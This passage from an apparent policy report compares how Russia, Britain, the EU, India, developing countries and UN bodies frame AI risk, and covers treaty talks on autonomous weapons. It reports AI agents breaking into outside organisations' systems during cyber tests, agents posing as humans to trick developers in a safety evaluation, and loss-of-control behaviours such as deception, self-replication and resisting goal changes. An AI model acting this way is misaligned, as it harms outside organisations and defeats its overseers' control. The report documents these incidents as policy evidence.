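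This is close to Washington's position on cyberattacks. Putin also said that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, though his diplomats have opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. His remark about masters of the world implies a risk of military inferiority, but he spoke much more directly about foreign software.

Putin seems to have come closest to describing loss of control when, as the business outlet RBC reported, he called for human control over the actions of AI agents. Vesti reported that he also warned that AI's access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. He did not mention a system that resists its operators in either remark. In another passage, which RIA Novosti quotes at length, he said that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy". He said agents now plan their own work, connect to other devices, analyse their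 data and correct their own errors to reach a goal that a person has set. He presented this as progress. A safety researcher could use nearly the same list to explain how the OpenAI and Claude models had got into other organisations' computers that summer.

Some Russian experts have thought about the problem for years. In 2021, Russian companies and officials launched a voluntary ethics code with a passage on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The passage asks developers to cooperate in preventing threats from "general" AI and says the state should control its use. The code predates the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, though the passage is only a few lines long.

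The most apocalyptic language came from the Russian Orthodox Church. On the evening of Putin's speech, RBC reported in a headline that Patriarch Kirill, its head, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI. Kirill is a close ally of the Kremlin, but he does not make its technology policy.

### What state media report about American laboratories

On 31 July 2026 the Russian state outlet RT opened its Russian-language article *Anthropic сообщила о взломе её моделью Claude систем трёх организаций* (2026) with Anthropic's statement that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. The same day another state outlet, Sputnik, opened its article for readers abroad, *Anthropic's AI Model Hacks 3 Real Systems During Training* (2026), in much the same way. Neither opening accuses Anthropic of exaggerating or of plotting against its competitors.

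Sputnik's phrase "during training" makes the incidents sound more alarming than they do in Global Times, which counted four by September and placed them in cybersecurity tests. In such a test, developers ask a model to attack something, and it goes on to attack the wrong target. If a model started hacking outsiders in ordinary training, nobody would have asked it to hack at all.

Less than a week later, RT's *ИИ-агенты Anthropic и OpenAI притворились людьми, пытаясь обмануть разработчиков* (2026) relayed findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Agents built on models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had pretended to be human and tried to trick developers into helping with a cyberattack. The article's opening explains that this happened in a safety evaluation, but the headline does not, so someone who read only the headline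 would think the agents had deceived real victims. RT otherwise treats the British institute as a reliable source, and it may see no need to embellish a Western government's bad news about American AI.

The longer article *«Границы способностей не знает никто»* (2026) ("Nobody knows the limits of its abilities"), which RT published in Russian on 2 December, is more ambivalent. It starts with Anthropic's announcement that it had found a theoretical way to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two security standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. RT then contrasts developers' assurances that the technology is harmless with warnings from OpenAI and Amodei. RT also reports that Amodei announced a suspension of model development. That would be a much bigger step than the slowdown he proposed in September, and RT's report alone is not enough to establish it. After describing these frightening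 events, RT reassures readers with its experts' conclusion that AI is unlikely to harm humanity, although nobody yet knows what it can really do.

Sputnik's September story on Amodei, largely borrowed from Global Times, used the containment frame and was much more hostile than any of these. This may be because news of a break-in embarrasses an American company even without hostile commentary, while a proposal to restrict China invites an argument about motives.

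A few stories from two outlets cannot show how Russian media usually cover AI. Determining whether RT's restraint in July was typical would require counting stories over several years and including TASS and the main television channels. What audiences thought of the coverage is even harder to determine.

### One official, two languages

Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov presents much of Russia's case on AI abroad, and Russian and English reports of it have differed somewhat. On 8 July 2026, RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026) reported in Russian that Alimov found it alarming that two countries, the United States and China, held 90 percent of the world's AI capacity. The next day, Sputnik's English-language *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) opened with his view that AI should not serve "a narrow circle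 of states and corporations", without naming any country in the headline or opening.

These may have been separate remarks, and diplomats often avoid names. But the vaguer wording suits a foreign audience, because many readers will assume that the narrow circle is American, and Moscow avoids complaining publicly about its most important partner. Anyone who expects Russia and China to negotiate as a bloc will learn more from the Russian version.

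State media also reported in both English and Russian on Alimov's reaction to Trump's renaming of AI. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him calling the new term a departure from "human-centeredness", which for him includes keeping people in charge of significant decisions. He linked it to an American strategy of dominance, unilateral sanctions and a growing digital divide. Vesti published the same criticism in Russian and added Moscow's alternative: the principles of the UN Charter, sovereign equality, non-interference in other countries' affairs, and developers who obey national laws. Sputnik's English story does not include this alternative, and ends with background on Trump's threat to treat people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as enemies.

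Alimov's objection is weak because Trump's order removed no safeguard. He would have had a better argument if he had criticized the confusion the new term causes in international talks.

English and Russian coverage of Putin's November speech differed mainly in emphasis. Sputnik's English headline was about spreading AI through the economy, and its report mentioned the rise in incidents only briefly, leaving out the phrase "black October". A headline from RT in Russian said that critical infrastructure needed protection from AI incidents. The difference in headlines may mean little, because Russian agencies split the speech into many short items, each with its own headline, while Sputnik put most of it into one story.

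### Does Russia offer rules of its own?

Russia's main recent proposal on AI is a United Nations resolution. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) quotes Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN envoy, saying that supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. He called the text deliberately unpolitical, although Sputnik's headline presents it as a challenge to the West. RT likewise told Russian readers that Moscow had overcome Western resistance.

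According to Sputnik's Chinese edition, the draft resolution opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries or companies, calls for developing countries to have more access to it, and excludes military uses. As Russian diplomats present it, the resolution belongs to the development frame and does little about dangerous models. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December, but its resolutions on such subjects are not binding. The vote was also less impressive than Sputnik made it sound. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so even if every vote in favour came from the group, dozens of its members did not vote for the draft.

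Russia also offers other countries cooperation on AI directly. In October 2026, RIA Novosti reported that a foreign ministry official had said Russia was ready to share its AI expertise without political conditions. The agency filed the story under Africa. At AI Journey in 2024, Putin presented a network that links AI associations and developers from the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. The network can help researchers work together, but it cannot set or enforce safety rules. BRICS leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance in 2025, but they wanted the UN to lead and did not create their own regulator.

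China has gone much further than Russia, with its World AI Cooperation Organization, its proposal for UN testing and its detailed list of AI risks. Russian officials, like China's, emphasize sovereignty and oppose Western dominance, but they say less about technical safety, and their own ideas mostly concern access and the authority of national law. The two governments' interests also differ, because China can offer other countries some of the world's strongest open models, while Russia would become dependent on China if it relied on them. A rule against monopoly would protect Russia from Chinese companies as well as American ones.

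Russia cares which part of the UN deals with AI. On 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council's meeting on AI, the legal news agency RAPSI reported that Russia's UN mission saw a high risk of the Council's Western members imposing their "narrowly self-interested" approach on everyone else, at the expense of more inclusive bodies. The warning makes little sense as a description of the danger to Russia, which is a permanent member of the Council and can veto any binding resolution on AI. Other countries, though, have good reason to prefer a forum where they all have a seat.

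## How do Britain, the European Union, India and developing countries describe the risk?

Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, at the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The later text was much easier to sign because governments had by then dropped almost all mention of catastrophe.

| Summit | Danger in the main text | Who signed | Who did not |
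|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government that attended |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Mainly threats to reliable information | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
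| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | General concern for security and trust | 88 countries and organisations, later 91, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia | No leading AI power |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a summary by the British defence industry association ADS Group. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the governments all agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". That is a little stronger than the declaration, in which they warned of potential catastrophic harm from the most capable models but did not mention human survival.

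The British hosts presented safety as a condition for benefiting from AI. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan called dealing with the risks "the only way to safely unlock extraordinary opportunities". Xi Jinping made much the same argument in Shanghai almost three years later.

In Seoul, ministers were more specific. They described AI that might deceive people to escape oversight, or copy and adapt itself without permission, and AI that might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. Before the next summit, in Paris, they planned to propose thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China took part but did not sign their statement. It probably didn't object to the description of the danger, since its standards committee TC260 listed self-copying AI as a risk four months later. The 16 companies that promised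 in Seoul to publish safety frameworks included one from China, Zhipu AI.

The emphasis had already begun to change there. In a separate declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals.

### Loss of control in European law

The EU turned the Bletchley language into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

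Regulators presume that a model falls into this category if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer calculations. The developer of a model in this category must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

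Loss of control appears in a recital, not in the definition. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding. This one refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken from the Bletchley Declaration, and to models that copy themselves or train other models.

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Experts drafted it to show companies how to comply, and they named four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

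- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

In the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, power-seeking, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. A signatory has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model against that limit, and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. If a risk is too high, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

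This is far more precise than anything Xi or Donald Trump has said about losing control of AI, and the drafters did not need to blame a rival for the danger. It also affects foreign companies that want European customers. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

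The law's weak point is that it regulates products. It does not cover military AI, and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, yet OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, but it is uncertain how far regulators could enforce that before a release.

European leaders also describe AI as a race. In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Lawmakers left the duties on systemic risk in place, so the EU has been readier to relax its rules on everyday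 harms than those on catastrophe.

### Paris changes the subject

France had its own reasons for shifting the summits' focus away from catastrophic risk. In 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for general-purpose models, while the French company Mistral was trying to catch up with American rivals. President Emmanuel Macron used the 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

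The signatories in Paris praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, then turned to access, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. They did not adopt the thresholds planned in Seoul. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* counts 61 signatories in Paris and lists safety as one of their four priorities: "safe, ethical, open, and inclusive AI development".

The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign, gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance objected to excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was just following the United States, which the British prime minister's office denied.

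Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suggested that the threat was people misusing AI rather than AI itself, but staff continued to study loss of control. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

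### India's case for development

At the Paris summit, which he chaired with Macron, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans. He answered that only humans could determine their collective future. He also argued that governance was about both managing risks and giving everyone access to AI, especially in the Global South.

A year later, India hosted the first of the summits held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The preamble to the summit's declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all" (reprinted in NewsX, *What is Delhi AI Declaration*). Signatories recognised the importance of affordable AI resources for enabling "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" (quoted in Business Today, *86 countries back India AI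 Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out this goal of "democratising" AI as one everyone had accepted.

The declaration has seven parts, which the Indian hosts called chakras. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills among them. One part covers secure and trusted AI, but signatories mainly endorsed technical solutions and voluntary measures by industry. The declaration contains nothing comparable to the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, also describes the principles as voluntary.

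India had commercial reasons for this approach, as France did. According to NewsX, Vaishnaw said the summit brought more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. But the Indian government does recognise the danger. In domestic guidelines published in November 2025, the IT ministry listed loss of control among the risks. It also adopted the principle of "innovation over restraint", meaning that, all else being equal, officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution.

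### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

The clearest statements of the development frame come from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member had a seat, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Just before the meeting, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the meeting's central question as whether AI could benefit all of humanity "safely, fairly and without causing 'catastrophic harm'".

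Delegates first heard from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and serve independently of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its preliminary report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because it feared they would politicise the evidence.

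They also found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Officials were soon citing the 90 percent total in diplomatic settings. Saudi Arabia's communications minister used a similar figure in Geneva, two days before Russia's Alimov did.

In its statement to the meeting, the Group of 77 (2026), speaking with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and did not mention catastrophic risk. The group wanted money, technology transfer and lasting support for universities and regulators, not just training courses. It accepted that human oversight, transparency and accountability were essential, but added that "these principles must be accompanied by concrete support".

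South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, makes more ambitious demands in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It proposes treating training data as a sovereign resource, so that countries control how others use it, and making technology transfer mandatory. Mohamed Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, compared data to the natural resources that Africans had refused to give away, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He said Africa had less than 2 percent of the world's data centres.

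China's influence was clearest in a statement that Zambia read for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia founded. The group asked governments not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, a request that resembles Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. But it also proposed that countries share risk assessment tools and data from safety tests.

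Some leaders of smaller countries spoke directly about control of AI. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". He thought voluntary principles were not enough and asked for auditable rules. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, called preventing existential risks decisive for a secure future. Neither country has a leading AI company, so neither had commercial interests to lose by saying this. Still, their statements show that a government can worry about both exclusion and loss of control.

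### Does development crowd out catastrophe?

There is good evidence that governments do not treat catastrophe as their top priority. The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in these, while most other groups put safety first. The organisers placed AI's opportunities and the AI divide ahead of safety on the agenda.

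The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later identified four areas of emerging agreement. The abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights (especially children's) and international cooperation. The list omits loss of control, although the scientists had described it in the same hall and said that making AI behave as intended was an unsolved problem.

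Some of the criticism comes from the Global South. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, Aneja and Gupta (2026) objected to the "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more access to AI is always good, which they thought the order of topics reflected. They argued that this assumption obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They are mainly concerned with rights and corporate power, but the argument also applies to catastrophe, since a government that sees lack of access as the problem has little reason to ask whether a model is safe to deploy.

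Rich countries encouraged this assumption long before the Dialogue. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then offered national leadership as the answer. A developing country that believes them will naturally fear missing out more than moving too fast.

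But developing countries can rank capacity first without rejecting safety. France took catastrophe out of the summit texts in 2025, and the United States then opposed almost any international safety rule, so developing countries were not mainly responsible for the change. The United States was so little involved in Geneva that Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or peripheral, although a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and growth. It seems more likely that development took the place of a subject that others had already dropped. In New Delhi, the focus on development produced a text that Washington, Beijing and Moscow could all sign because it required so little of them.

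Defenders of the development frame reply that countries without frontier laboratories will not support rules that offer them nothing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a strong precedent. China and India needed the ozone layer as much as anyone, but they stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the alternatives. They joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries.

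The comparison is weaker in one respect. China and India could have made enough of those chemicals to undo the treaty, whereas most countries cannot build a frontier model, so the United States and China could limit the greatest dangers on their own. That may change as other countries add computing power. Kazakhstan's digital minister told the Geneva meeting about plans for at least one gigawatt of AI computing, and Saudi Arabia's minister spoke of six gigawatts. A company could train its models in such places to escape strict rules at home. Kazakhstan also has a choice of partners. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, and it has shown interest in China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

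Whether development aid makes AI safer depends on what governments give. Money for regulators and testing laboratories would help countries find faults that American and Chinese developers miss. The panel's security experts said that gaps in local data made it particularly hard to predict how models would fail in the Global South. Mandatory technology transfer and more open models would also help poorer countries, but could give dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them. South Centre asked for both kinds of help. It also asked for developing countries to take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", which safety negotiators could grant without giving up much.

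The UN offers little time to work this out. The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

### The Manchester Compact

In late 2026 Britain again described AI risk in the language of the 2023 Bletchley summit. In April its technology secretary, Kendall, had warned in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Andy Burnham's predecessor talked in the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (UK government, 2026) about communities left behind, concentrated wealth and children's safety online. Shortly before Burnham took over, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not one of his priorities.

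By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a committee of the House of Commons that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

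- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

Burnham's main evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's experts thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

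Burnham also cited a cyberattack on Britain's pensions ministry the week before, which officials suspected AI had made possible. The example made the danger more vivid for the public, but if the officials were right, it was a case of people misusing AI, not losing control of it.

The Compact clearly fits the shared-danger frame, since Burnham blamed no country. Its first guardrail, that AI will do "what we want", is much vaguer than the EU's code. Almost any government could promise this, and the Chinese and British governments want different things from a chatbot. The institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and these could supply the missing detail.

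The United States is the most obvious obstacle. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that American officials would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham might avoid this problem by having existing institutes do the independent checks. Enikos, a Greek news site, summarised a Politico report that called his plan a "coalition of the willing" and listed China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further obstacles. A coalition without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it needs to restrain.

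Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law. Britain's position is therefore also open to doubt, because it is asking other countries to accept principles that it has not yet written into such a law itself.

The G20 also includes India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union, and none of the four guardrails promises them money or computing power. Burnham did offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries. This is close to South Centre's request in Geneva that developing countries be able to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems for themselves. If Burnham paid to train their evaluators, he would have something to offer governments that care more about development than about AI escaping human control.

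## How do governments argue about limits on military AI?

Most new AI rules and forums leave out weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the UN's Global Dialogue deals only with non-military AI. Governments argue about armed AI mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members, now 128 countries, have been discussing autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

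### Three positions and the words that carry them

Around 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Most of them would ban weapons that people cannot adequately control and limit the rest, for example by restricting how long a weapon may search for targets and over what area. In a negotiating text, this position depends on words such as "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "protocol" (a treaty attached to the CCW). UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the same language in November 2026 when he asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

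Other governments prefer voluntary principles of "responsible use", whose key words are "should" and "appropriate". Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, so an officer who switches on a missile defence system in the morning and lets it fire by itself all day may have exercised enough judgment.

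The third position is that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armies to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Governments that hold this view prefer the verbs "clarify" and "codify", because clarifying a law adds no new duty. They are right that a commander who sends a drone to attack a crowded market commits a crime whether or not the drone steers itself. But existing law does not specify what a person must know or do before a machine attacks, and supporters of a treaty want it to.

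A government can hold two of these positions at once. The United States and Britain have both argued that existing law is enough while promoting voluntary principles.

### What China would ban

In 2018 China told the CCW talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. That made it the only one of the leading military powers to ask for a binding ban. Its working paper of 2022 divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics:

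- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expected

China's diplomats wrote that the list was not exhaustive, but the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features, and few do. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source and explodes. It is lethal, and no person selects the radar it attacks. But it attacks only radars and does not learn, so it would remain legal. Even an ordinary landmine would fall outside the definition, because it does not learn either.

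Under the paper's test, weapons are acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. A drone trained to recognise soldiers and kill them without human approval could therefore be acceptable, provided that its operators could call it off and its use complied with the laws of war.

No sensible army would want a weapon that met China's definition, since it might attack the army's own troops and nobody could stop it. A weapon that kills regardless of the target is also already illegal. China could therefore sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

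Negotiators could still use part of the definition. A ban on any autonomous weapon without an off switch, whether or not it can learn, would use one of China's own criteria and cover far more weapons. Beijing might refuse, but negotiators would learn something from its refusal.

### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia argued in 2017 that the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. It has also maintained that existing law applies fully and needs no updating. The argument about examples is weaker now, because activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a large scale, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

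American diplomats made a more developed case in 2018, arguing that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate and that a ban could block such improvements. The need for autonomy is clearest in defensive systems, because a ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a volley of incoming missiles. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies proposed draft articles that would have banned autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The proposal would have added little to existing bans.

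The Trump administration considers UN efforts to control AI counterproductive and has been less willing to discuss rules at the UN. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the US and Russia both prefer open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol.

### How a treaty mandate became a promise to "elaborate"

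These preferences shaped the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year, as Løvold (2026) described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, allowed an extra year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to that proposal:

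| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Start negotiations and finish a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
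| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no prohibitions or restrictions |

The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. Russia had already blocked the agenda this way on the Monday. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the delay to a dispute over observers' rights, and Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) had predicted that Russia would object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. By the end of the week, the head of Russia's delegation was reportedly telling others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

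Løvold, writing in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Washington as well as Moscow for the weak result. Reuters attributed it chiefly to Russian opposition, but also listed the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. According to both, the final text leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

### Who votes for what in New York

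No government can veto a resolution in the General Assembly, so Austria and other supporters of a treaty have brought one on autonomous weapons to its First Committee, which handles disarmament, every year since 2023. They have asked for more each time. The first resolution requested a report collecting governments' views, according to the UN. The next set up talks in New York that were open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). In 2025 the sponsors wanted the CCW to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). By 2026 they were asking it to "advance to negotiations".

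The table gives the committee's votes, except in the last row, which shows the full Assembly's vote on a separate resolution about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

| Subject and date | Yes | No | Abstained | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India, Belarus, Mali, Niger |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
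| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic |

Russia has opposed all of these resolutions. The United States voted for the first two on autonomous weapons under Biden and against the next two under Trump. Britain also voted for the first two and did not oppose the others. India opposed only the first. China has never voted no, but it abstained in 2023 and again when the full Assembly confirmed the resolution in December 2025.

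Small changes in the vote totals mean little because they often depend on which delegates are in the room. The Assembly's final count in 2024 was 166 in favour, five more than in committee. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) traces the increase to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada. Support held steady while the sponsors moved from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, which is more significant.

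The resolution was carefully worded to call for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so a government that dislikes binding rules can vote for it. Such a government can also vote yes in New York, where the resolution binds nobody, knowing that Russia will block a treaty in Geneva. Campaigners who cite the 163 votes as support for a treaty are therefore counting some governments that have promised much less.

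### Declarations of responsible use

The main voluntary text is the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented it in February 2023 and opened a revised version for signature that November. Endorsing governments agree that their armed forces should review the legality of new AI weapons, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

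More than 50 governments, including Britain, endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India did not. The February draft had included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials left it out of the November version. It would have applied only to the very few signatories that have nuclear weapons.

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague, the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer "Blueprint for Action", in which governments affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, including the United States and Britain. China attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers did not invite Russia.

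At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States joined China in declining. The text contained 20 principles on subjects such as human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The signatories promised to share information about how they oversee these weapons only where this was consistent with national security, so each of them can choose to share nothing.

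Supporters of voluntary principles argue that major powers will endorse such principles but would reject a treaty. The 2023 summit supported this view, because Washington and Beijing both endorsed its text, the vaguest of the summits' texts. Neither endorsed the latest text, even though it was non-binding, which undermines the argument.

### Speaking for restraint and voting against it

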